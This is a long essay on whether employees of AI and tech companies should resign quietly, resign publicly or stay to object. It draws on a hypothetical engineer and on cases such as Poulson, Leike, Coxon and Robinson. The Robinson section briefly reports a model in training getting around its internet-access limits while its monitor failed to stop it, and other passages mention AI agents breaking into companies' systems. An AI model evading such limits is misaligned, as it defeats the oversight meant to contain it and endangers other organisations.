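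Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the campaign offered few details. In the accompanying New York Times article, the only specific complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied doing so. Platformer also argued that letters like the campaign's don't connect broad fears to particular products and decisions, or explain what safe development would involve.

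The criticism is fair, but Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might have kept the signatories from saying more. Kokotajlo's complaint, which readers in 2024 had no way to check, later gained support. AIWI's anonymous cases include a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety committee's approval, which seems to be the same episode.

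OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline around the time of the letter, and California later gave some AI staff legal protection. AIWI says in its case collection that Kokotajlo and the letter significantly influenced the California law, but elsewhere it says the direct link is unknown. The second statement is safer because lawmakers also heard from many other people.

The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. They were warning governments about a future danger, so they had less need to document a particular fault than someone accusing a company of skipping a test.

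The letter may have made it easier for the heads of the largest AI companies to endorse a slower pace that September, since so many of their staff already had. But serious security incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation also drew attention to the issue. The voluntary accord that six companies then signed with President Trump fell well short of the international effort the employees had asked for.

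An open letter would be a poor choice for Ruth and her colleagues. Describing the leak in detail would help attackers, and writing only that the company should respect privacy wouldn't tell retailers what to fix. In a private report to a regulator, they can name the fault, the launch date and the person who approved the release.

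## Resigning quietly or in public

Suppose the board doesn't answer Ruth's email and she decides to leave. Setting aside whether she should, she has to choose how much to say about her reasons.

### Four ways to leave

| What she does | What it can achieve | What she gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves silently | Ends her part in the work and protects her references | Any chance that her departure will warn someone |
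| Tells management why | Gives managers a last chance to act and leaves a record that they knew | Pressure from outside, since only the company hears her reason |
| Publishes a general reason | Tells recruits, reporters and colleagues that an insider is worried | Some future jobs, and a claim that readers could check |
| Publishes specific evidence | Lets outsiders check the claim and ask for a particular change | Legal safety, and perhaps shoppers' safety if attackers learn the trick |

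To outsiders, a silent resignation looks the same as a move to a better-paid job. In a company of 5,000 people where 10% leave each year, about ten leave every week, and nobody will guess that one of them resigned over a leak.

Telling management is only slightly harder than resigning without explanation. Many companies hold an exit interview, but the notes may never reach anyone who can delay a launch. Ruth should write to the person who approved the release and copy in the compliance office. If a shopper later sues, a court can demand that letter, and the company will find it hard to deny that it knew about the problem.

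When Mrinank Sharma left a senior safety job at Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. This reason is worrying from a safety researcher, but it is too general to identify a decision that Anthropic could reverse.

Two OpenAI stories from October 2024 show why it matters how specific a public criticism is. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very capable AI, resigned and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that a former researcher also alleged that OpenAI had broken copyright law in training its models. A court can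 rule on the copyright claim, whereas OpenAI could agree with Brundage and change nothing.

### Preparing to leave

Ruth should see a lawyer before she gives notice, because resigning can weaken her legal position. If an American company dismisses her for reporting the leak, she can sue. If she resigns, she generally has to prove in order to sue that the company made her job so intolerable that a reasonable person would have quit. She may also lose unemployment benefits.

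Next, Ruth should read her contracts and note when her shares vest. Her confidentiality agreement will probably still bind her after she leaves. Many companies also give leavers only 90 days to buy shares under their vested stock options. If she has 10,000 vested options at $2 each, she will need $20,000 within that time to buy shares she may be unable to sell.

If more shares vest in three weeks, she can reasonably wait for them. But she should decide what work she is willing to do in the meantime, and expect people to ask about the delay if she later speaks in public.

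Her resignation letter can be short. It should include the dates of her memo and her compliance report, what she asked for, and the fact that the order system still returns any customer's records. That way, one document contains all the warnings that might otherwise be spread across three inboxes.

The transcripts should stay on the company's systems. She shouldn't wipe her work laptop before returning it, even to remove personal messages, because the company could accuse her of destroying evidence. She can ask the IT department how to remove any personal files.

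The handover matters more than usual because the leak will still be there after she leaves. Her notes should list the tests she never ran, the state of the login restriction and the name of the person who promised to finish it. She should give the notes to her successor and also put them in the team's ticket system, because her successor may move to another project by Christmas.

She should write any public statement last, once she knows what she may say. It should be more specific than "The company no longer shares my values" without revealing the trick. She might write, "I resigned because the company released its shopping agent before finishing a privacy fix I had requested in writing. I have given the details to the Federal Trade Commission."

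Her lawyer should approve even that wording, since the missing fix may be confidential. She should also say whether she still holds shares in the company.

### Jack Poulson and Google's search engine for China

In August 2018, the news site The Intercept revealed that Google was developing a censored search engine for China under the name Dragonfly. Jack Poulson, a Google research scientist who worked on search, raised objections with managers and left at the end of the month. He wrote in his resignation letter that he wanted to avoid contributing to or profiting from the erosion of protections for dissidents.

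In September, about two months after objecting inside the company, he wrote to a Senate committee with details that senators could raise with Google. These included a prototype that would have let a Chinese partner company look up a person's searches by phone number.

Google called the work exploratory and said it wasn't close to launching a search product in China. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended the experiment that October and told Congress in December that Google had no plans to launch. In July 2019, another Google executive told senators that the company had ended the project.

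Poulson got the result he wanted, but he had a lot of help. About 1,400 colleagues had signed a letter of protest before he left, human-rights groups were campaigning against the project, and The Intercept kept publishing new details. He probably contributed most as a named witness whom reporters and senators could question. Google might have dropped the project without him, though perhaps later.

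### Jan Leike and OpenAI's priorities

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. In May 2024 he announced his resignation without giving a reason. Two days later he explained that he had disagreed for some time with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

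OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added that releases might take longer if the company needed time to make them safe. Before the end of the month, OpenAI's board set up a safety committee that included Altman.

But OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team that month, after its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had also left, so Leike's resignation did not get the team more computing power. Leike soon joined Anthropic to do similar research.

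Part of his complaint was easier to check because OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power in 2023. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1% or 2%. Two months after he left, reporters described hurried tests of GPT-4o, which also fitted his account. An employee whose company has broken a public promise can point to the promise and let reporters investigate the rest.

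### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon helped train models for about three years, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation on X, writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to do it as responsibly.

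In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and he didn't accuse the company of hiding a particular fault. He feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He mainly appealed to other researchers, asking them to think about what they were building and call for different conditions.

Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of this and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior staff tended to be more worried.

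These two were well placed to confirm Coxon's claim about what people building AI believe, but that doesn't make the belief true. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower.

Anthropic had not issued a company response when The Next Web published its article. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report MPR News published as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

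### David Robinson and trial and error

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In a passage quoted by Reuters, he wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next, it is failing" to take enough care. He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, so his criticism was of the way they worked.

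Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. He had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk management, according to a summary of the essay in 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). That detail is useful because OpenAI could respond by naming such people or hiring some.

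He also discussed failures that OpenAI had already disclosed. In one, a model in training got around limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down, as it was designed to do. Using public incidents let him give examples without revealing confidential ones.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. OpenAI also said it was tightening security, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

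The company had some recent evidence for this reply. That week it had shelved the launch of a new Astra model that failed its safety tests. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) also reports that the company had stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. But Robinson could fairly answer that a careful company would have prevented more of those incidents instead of reacting to them.

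### How much the departures changed

View counts are a rough measure of attention. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Sharma's announcement drew about a million views in two days, Leike's post drew 6.1 million, and Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days. Coxon's post drew at least 16 times as many views as Leike's with a very similar warning.

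Lichtenberg attributes much of the gap to timing. By September 2026, many Americans were already angry about data centres, and AI agents had recently broken into other companies' systems. He also describes an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so 100 million views don't make Coxon more likely to be right than Leike.

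Influence on decisions is much harder to measure, since nobody can see what the company would have done if the person had left quietly.

| Person | Objection | What happened afterwards | Other likely causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poulson | One product | Google ended Dragonfly within a year | Press reports, protests by colleagues, questions in Congress |
| Leike | Too little priority for safety | OpenAI set up a board safety committee but dissolved his team | Sutskever's departure and the dispute over exit agreements |
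| Coxon | The race to superintelligence | Politicians called for action, and company heads endorsed a slower pace that month | Agents' attacks on other companies and the staff letter in July |
| Robinson | A culture of trial and error | OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the company | It said it was already working more with outside testers |

Dates can rule out some explanations. Robinson's essay can't have caused OpenAI to shelve the Astra launch, because OpenAI shelved it before the essay came out. His earlier work on safety reports may have contributed to that decision, but that would be an effect of his staying at the company.

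Politicians noticed Coxon's warning. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Neither response obliged Anthropic to do anything.

The evidence that speaking out influenced a company is stronger when the company had refused a specific request, granted it soon after someone spoke out, and had no other obvious reason to change its mind. None of these four resignations meets all of these conditions. Poulson's comes closest because Google dropped the project he objected to, but the company took nearly a year to say so.

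### Leaving over a product or over the direction of AI

Someone who resigns over a product can ask for a change the company is able to make, and everyone can see later whether the company made it. Google could cancel Dragonfly and keep the rest of its business, and Ruth's employer could meet her objection with 20 working days of engineering.

Coxon objected to a race among several companies, so Anthropic couldn't have satisfied him by fixing a model. If it had stopped work, OpenAI and others might have continued. A resignation like his is mainly an appeal to governments, other researchers and the public, who may take years to respond. Leike's and Robinson's resignations fall in between. One company can act on their objections by giving its safety staff more computers or hiring people from the nuclear industry, but not by withdrawing a single product.

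The two kinds of resignation also need different evidence. Ruth knows more about her agent than almost anyone outside the company, and thirty transcripts can support her claim. Coxon saw closely, through his work, how quickly models were improving and how companies behaved, but he couldn't observe whether AI will kill people in 2030. His account of the companies therefore deserves more weight than his forecast.

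If Ruth objects to both the leak and the whole industry, she should make the two objections in separate statements. Otherwise a retailer may read her request for a privacy fix as one more argument about superintelligence.

### Objections to public resignations

Critics often say that the company will replace the person who leaves, and a rich frontier company may be able to do this easily. If Anthropic quickly hired another researcher to train models, Coxon's absence slowed it very little. But his successor couldn't undo the effect of his warning, so the argument is stronger against quitting quietly to slow the company down than against quitting in public. It is also weaker when the person has rare knowledge. Ruth's successor might need months to learn how the agent uses the order system, although that could also delay the repair.

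Another objection is that people leave technology companies all the time. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained there. If 15% of staff leave in an ordinary year, a team of 30 would lose four or five people, so about 14 departures is a lot. But Kokotajlo couldn't speak for everyone's reasons, and people often follow a manager they like to a new employer.

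What someone gives up by leaving can help distinguish a protest from an ordinary job change. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic equity would have started to vest, and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic equity suggests he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

Robinson met the opposite suspicion. Some readers of his essay joked that people at AI companies discover their consciences after their shares vest, and proposed that anyone who leaves for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they own and have sold. Others replied that people without savings often can't afford to speak, and that having money doesn't make a warning false. Disclosure is still a good idea because it lets readers judge the motive and return to the argument.

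The hardest objection to answer is that vague warnings can't be checked. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon named no project to stop, proposed no law and gave no example of leaders ignoring a danger. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and warned that fear without details would lead to terrible policy.

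Confidentiality agreements explain some vagueness, and Coxon may have had no hidden misconduct to reveal. Forlini also conceded that a warning with few details could make it easier for other researchers to speak, since they wouldn't feel they had to prove everything. Hubinger and Marks did speak up, but they had their own knowledge to draw on. A regulator reading Coxon's post would still have had to work out which tests to demand.

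A person who is leaving can often make a claim that others can check, without publishing any secrets. Ruth could advise retailers to ask every supplier of a shopping agent to prove that its order system returns only the logged-in customer's records, which a supplier can do in ten minutes if the system has that restriction.

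## Weighing resignation against staying to object

The board doesn't answer, and the agent launches with full access to orders. Ruth can resign, or she can stay and keep asking for the login restriction. If she resigns, the leak may never come up at planning meetings again. But her managers will stop believing she might leave if she stays no matter what happens.

### Hirschman's trade-off

Hirschman (2008) noted in *Exit and voice* that people can combine exit and voice, and that the possibility of exit can strengthen voice. Gehlbach assumes in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* that leaders can prevent a harmful departure by changing their policy. In the model, members who have a voice then get a share of the joint gain from preventing the departure.

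Ruth can bargain only if replacing her would cost the company more than disconnecting the agent from the order system. Many technology workers have lost some bargaining power. JS Tan, co-author of a book on the industry, told Blanc (2026), in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, that employers used to live up to many of their employees' values because unhappy staff could easily find other jobs. Tan says that since 2022, companies have cut spending and singled out groups such as AI ethics teams for layoffs. Judging by their pay, leading AI researchers still seem scarce, so their threats to leave are probably more credible than Ruth's.

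Voice can suffer once people leave. Hirschman wanted to know why Nigeria's railways performed so badly when they had to compete with trucks. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, he concluded that the businesses most likely to complain, which might have forced an improvement, had quickly moved their cargo to the roads. Managers didn't much mind the lost revenue because the government subsidised the railways.

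Hirschman applied the same argument to public schools that lose their richer families. Lowenstein (2025) points out that the parents who stay and complain have two disadvantages, because public schools respond weakly to complaints and the most influential critics have left.

A testing team can decline when the engineers who object most resign. Suppose three of its ten engineers raise nine of its twelve objections each year. If those three resign, the team loses 30% of its people and 75% of its objections, and managers may think it has become easier to work with.

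*Models of Man and Models of Policy* explains that the best mix of exit (leaving) and voice (objecting) depends on the situation. Customers who leave probably send the clearest warning when many companies sell nearly identical products, while public schools are at the opposite extreme. An AI company can resemble both, because it loses revenue when a customer cancels but may lose none when a safety tester resigns. A single retailer's refusal to connect its records could therefore have more effect than Ruth's resignation.

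Loyalty can keep the most demanding employees at a company long enough for managers to hear their objections. It stops helping when an employee would stay no matter what the company did.

Later research on workplaces added a fourth response, neglect, in which employees stay but stop making an effort. Loyalty there usually means waiting patiently for things to improve, which is more passive than what Hirschman meant. Neglect is especially dangerous in testing because someone who has given up can still run the scripts and file the report, and the company will believe its safety check works. If Ruth notices that she hasn't mentioned the leak for two months, she is no longer staying to object.

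### The argument over frontier companies

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, people worried about AI argued over whether others should resign too. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026) appealed to researchers he had taught or influenced. He accepted that there are "real reasons to continue", above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough.

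Bengio wants these researchers to help organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in October 2026. Bengio is therefore recruiting as well as advising, although he says the same fears led him to take up this work.

Some critics oppose taking any job at a frontier AI company, even in safety. They argue that research on controlling models also makes the models easier to sell, and that the revenue pays for more powerful ones. For example, training models on human ratings began partly as safety research and then helped turn chatbots into successful products.

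A more permissive view is that each role should be judged separately. Someone who protects a model from theft may reduce the danger even if the company as a whole increases it. Most jobs in research, sales and marketing mainly help the company grow and move faster, so they are harder to defend on these grounds.

The blogger Scott Alexander opposes calls for everyone to quit, a strategy he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his case. Alexander's first choice is a global pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen. The outcome would then depend on companies that are serious about alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He thinks telling their concerned staff to leave would weaken those companies when they mattered most. Hirschman had a similar worry about the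 railways.

Others stay and criticise the race in public, as two of Coxon's senior colleagues at Anthropic did. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, which evaluates AI systems independently. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that the public can't support restraint unless it can see what happens inside the companies.

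### Whether a replacement would do the same

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if the employee left. Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have plenty of talented applicants, so a researcher who turns down a safety job doesn't slow the race at all. The person hired instead may be equally skilled but care less about human extinction. That person would do the research that helps release the current model and neglect work that might also apply to much more capable systems.

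A commenter on Halberstadt's post drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if equally good people will fill these jobs, anyone worried about extinction is free to work at a place like METR, where caring about the danger is probably a requirement. The commenter also doubted that equally good people would fill them, having seen safety jobs stay empty or go to weaker candidates. Halberstadt replied that he was addressing people who would otherwise do ordinary software work, and anyone with a better safety job elsewhere should keep it.

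Hiring someone is some evidence that the company expects them to do the job better than the next candidate, and very high pay suggests that skilled people are hard to find. A replacement therefore usually makes up for only part of the lost work. If a new engineer would do 80% as much harmful work as the one who left, the resignation prevents only the remaining 20%.

Ruth should consider separately who would do her work if she left and who would raise her objections. Another engineer might learn her code in a month but never ask about the leak. If she stays without objecting, this argument doesn't count in her favor, because a replacement could very easily stay silent too.

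Halberstadt admits that the same reasoning might justify building more powerful models, since someone else would build them anyway. He calls such work "obviously bad" and alignment research a borderline case, but says he has no clear-cut answer. Quitting may achieve little if someone else would take over the work, but that does not make the work acceptable.

### Influence from inside and outside

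Employees can see unreleased results, speak to the people making decisions and suggest a change while it is still easy to make. Improvements at one company can also spread to others. Anthropic published a policy for managing catastrophic risk in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies soon afterwards.

Some people stay so they can sound the alarm in an emergency. But a junior employee may not see the most important information. She can probably blow the whistle only once, because the company can move her off sensitive work even if the law stops it from firing her. And the danger may grow so gradually that she never finds a single fact that would convince outsiders. Ruth doesn't have that last problem, since she can demonstrate the leak in an afternoon.

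An employee could compromise by staying and criticizing the company publicly. Officials may conclude that the danger is exaggerated if the people closest to the technology never mention it in public, and her criticism can correct that impression. But companies often control which employees give interviews, and someone who embarrasses her employer may lose that permission along with some influence over colleagues. She can first try a modest statement, such as repeating what her chief executive has already said about the risks. If she can't do even that, she probably has less influence inside the company than she thinks.

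A former employee can speak more freely but knows less about the company with each month that passes. Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious that resigning while raising the alarm works. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's announcement. But that doesn't show that a tenth resignation would attract as much attention, or that attention leads to safer products.

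Resigning and staying to object can also work together when different people do them. Coxon's warning was more credible because senior staff who had stayed confirmed that colleagues shared his fears. If they had all resigned on the same day, the protest might have been louder, but Anthropic would have had fewer critics inside. Halberstadt nevertheless expects a coordinated resignation to have much more influence than refusing to apply for the job.

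### Taking part in harm

For some people, the likely results don't settle whether to resign. Mowshowitz writes that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. His standard goes further than Michael Davis's theory of complicity, under which Ruth could clear herself by revealing what she knows. Someone who thinks the work itself is wrong has to stop doing it, even if she has objected many times.

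Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped. If they stop, less conscientious people take their places, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asks what would happen if everyone tried to help the "good" company win. He says this seems sensible from inside that company, but staff at its rivals can also believe that their own employer is the good one, and then everybody races. He rates his confidence in these views as only medium.

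Alexander replied that he also favours cooperation. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a pause that includes governments and his second is a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to agree on one. Pace finds Alexander's position distasteful and describes it as support for the lesser of two evils in a race to extinction.

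An employee who thinks her company is the exception can use Buterin's test and ask what evidence would persuade a fair-minded person at a competitor. A promise to be careful later wouldn't persuade that person, because any company can make one, but a delayed launch or an independent audit might.

The objection is weaker in Ruth's case. Her agent helps most shoppers, and one repair could make it acceptable, so she can reasonably work on it for a while to get that repair made. It would be much harder to justify adding new shops to the system in the meantime.

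### How a job can change someone's views

Bengio admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would solve them in time. He was a university professor, so working outside a frontier company isn't enough to prevent this kind of reasoning.

Employees may find it harder than outsiders to judge an AI company impartially. Their pay, friends and status can all depend on thinking that the company is doing roughly the right thing. People also tend to notice their influence on colleagues but miss their colleagues' influence on them. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which staff accept the race and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can.

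Ruth might also become less worried about the leak for a good reason, such as learning that the security team blocks most attackers after two attempts. To check whether her reason is good, she can write down today how dangerous she thinks the leak is and why, then reread the note in three months. If she is less worried by then, she should be able to name the fact that reassured her.

People who leave face pressures too. A former employee known for warning about AI may find it hard to say that the company has improved, particularly if her new job depends on donors who share her fears.

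### A worked example

Suppose Ruth measures each choice by the number of shoppers' addresses that it keeps from strangers over the next year, and counts leaving quietly as zero. These figures are invented:

- Staying for a year adds 2 leaks, because her work helps the company connect more shops.
- If she objects inside the company, she has a 15% chance of winning a repair that prevents 40 leaks.
- If she resigns in public, she has a 5% chance of persuading retailers to demand the restriction from every supplier, which would prevent 60.

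Staying and objecting for the year prevents 0.15 × 40 − 2 = 4 leaks on average, while resigning publicly now prevents 0.05 × 60 = 3, so staying looks slightly better.

But she can also object for six months and then leave in public if the company refuses. Assume that managers who are ever going to agree will do so in that time. Six months of work adds 1 leak, and there is an 85% chance that she will still need to resign. The result is

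0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 3 − 1 = 7.55.

The sequence does better because Ruth can still leave if her objection fails. She may be too hopeful about her managers, so the table also shows the results with a 5% chance that the objection succeeds. In the last column, a six-month delay also halves the value of a public exit, perhaps because most retailers will have signed long contracts by then.

| Choice | 15% chance of success inside | 5% chance | 5% chance, later exit worth half |
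| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave quietly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay for a year and object | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave in public now | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Object for six months, then leave in public if refused | 7.55 | 3.85 | 2.4 |

With the lower chance of success, staying all year only offsets the harm her work adds. The sequence is still the best option unless waiting makes her resignation less useful, in which case she should resign publicly now.

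She doesn't need to know her exact chance of success inside the company. If resigning later would be just as valuable as resigning now, objecting first is better whenever that chance is above about 2.7%. If waiting halves the value of resigning, the chance needs to be above about 6.5%. She can probably tell whether her chance is closer to 15% or to 1%, even if she can't tell 12% from 18%.

The harm from her own work also matters. If a year of it added 12 leaks, six months would add 6, and the value of the sequence would fall from 7.55 to 2.55 even with the higher chance of success. Resigning publicly at once would then be better. This supports judging each role separately, since someone who trains more powerful models may do far more harm by waiting than someone who tests them.

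### Personal cost and what the model omits

Ruth should keep her own losses out of these sums. If she valued preventing one leak at $1,000, a month's salary would outweigh the safety of several strangers, perhaps without her noticing that she had made that choice. She can instead list her losses separately beside each option. With $30,000 in savings and expenses of $5,000 a month, she can manage for six months without work. If she expects to need eight months to find a job, quitting now would leave her $10,000 short.

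She can then look for the best option she can bear, without pretending it protects the most people. If she stays for six months, she also earns six months' salary, which gives her a reason to overestimate her chance of success. A friend who doesn't work there can check her estimate.

In the model, success is all or nothing, but the company might fix half the problem. Every leak has the same weight, although one could get somebody killed. The model omits the possibility that the company will dismiss her first, or that her public statement will help attackers. It also omits the effect on colleagues, who may find it easier to speak after she does or may be more frightened if she is punished. The company's refusal could even make her later resignation more valuable, because she could show that she had given it a fair chance.

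The model also leaves out the view that some work is wrong whatever it achieves. Someone who holds that view about her job should leave, and can use the numbers only to decide how to leave.

The method is least reliable for extreme risks. If an employee thinks her company has a 10% chance of helping to kill everyone, she may multiply an enormous loss by a tiny estimate of her influence. Changing that estimate from one in a million to minus one in a million would reverse the answer, and she has no good way to tell which is right. She would do better to ask what her role directly contributes and whether she could do useful safety work elsewhere.

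### What usually decides the matter

The most important consideration is whether the company can still fix the fault before release, when a successful objection can prevent all of the harm. Ruth has missed that chance for the first version, so she should find out when the company will connect the next group of shops or release the next version. She has less reason to wait if the company can't fix the fault because the product's purpose is the problem.

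She also needs to know whether anyone has changed such a decision at this company before. Surveys of technology workers vary too much to estimate her chance of success, so her own company's record is a better guide, though it may be short. Even if managers refused all of the last five requests to delay a launch, the true success rate could be as high as 45%, because at that rate five refusals in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). She should therefore also look at who refused and why. Two refusals from the person who will decide her case are better evidence than five from a manager who has since left.

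Waiting is less harmful when the company can reverse the damage, as it could with wrongful refunds. It can't take back a leaked address, so Ruth should set a shorter deadline and ask for a temporary measure such as disconnecting the agent from the order system.

Finally, she has to be able to carry out what she plans. Someone whose visa depends on her job can look for another employer first, or report to a regulator while she stays. She shouldn't plan a six-month campaign that ends in resignation if she already knows she won't be able to resign.

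### Setting a deadline and a leaving condition

Ruth needs to choose the deadline before the next disappointment, because she will always have a reason to wait another month. In the worked example, if a public exit loses half its value evenly over six months, she loses about 0.25 from that decline and 0.17 from her own work for each month she waits, or 0.42 in total. Winning the repair prevents about 37 more leaks than resigning would. Waiting another month is therefore worthwhile only if her chance of winning the repair in that month is above 0.42/37, or about 1.1%.

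She should wait if the chance is 15% over six months, or about 2.7% a month, but go if it is 5%, or about 0.9% a month. In practice the chance varies from week to week. It may be fairly high in the week when managers divide up the next quarter's work and close to zero for two months afterwards, so the best deadline is usually just after the next real decision.

A leaving condition should name a fact that she can check, a date and what she will do. Ruth might write:

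"On 20 January the company decides its work for the quarter. If the login restriction isn't on the list with an engineer assigned to it, I will give notice on 21 January and say why."

She should add anything that would make her leave sooner, such as an order to tell a retailer that the records are safe. She can also set an earlier warning point. If the repair slips by two weeks, for example, she could go through her reasons with someone outside the company.

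Halberstadt recommends that people set such limits publicly before they join a frontier company, so that friends can hold them to account. A public limit is harder to abandon quietly, but managers may treat it as a threat and leave the employee out of important meetings. If Ruth expects that reaction, she can give dated copies of her limits to two friends who don't depend on the company. She will find it easier to keep her word if she saves part of her salary and has a social life outside work.

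Managers may offer something new on 19 January, so Ruth should decide beforehand what would justify an extension, and allow only one. A working version of the restriction that she can test would be a good reason to wait another three weeks, but a promise to "prioritise privacy" would not.

She should check whether the date she has set falls just after some of her shares vest. If it does, she can ask herself whether she would have chosen it anyway. She should also write down what counts as success. If the order system returns only the logged-in customer's records on that date, the condition for leaving hasn't been met, even if she resents how long the repair took.
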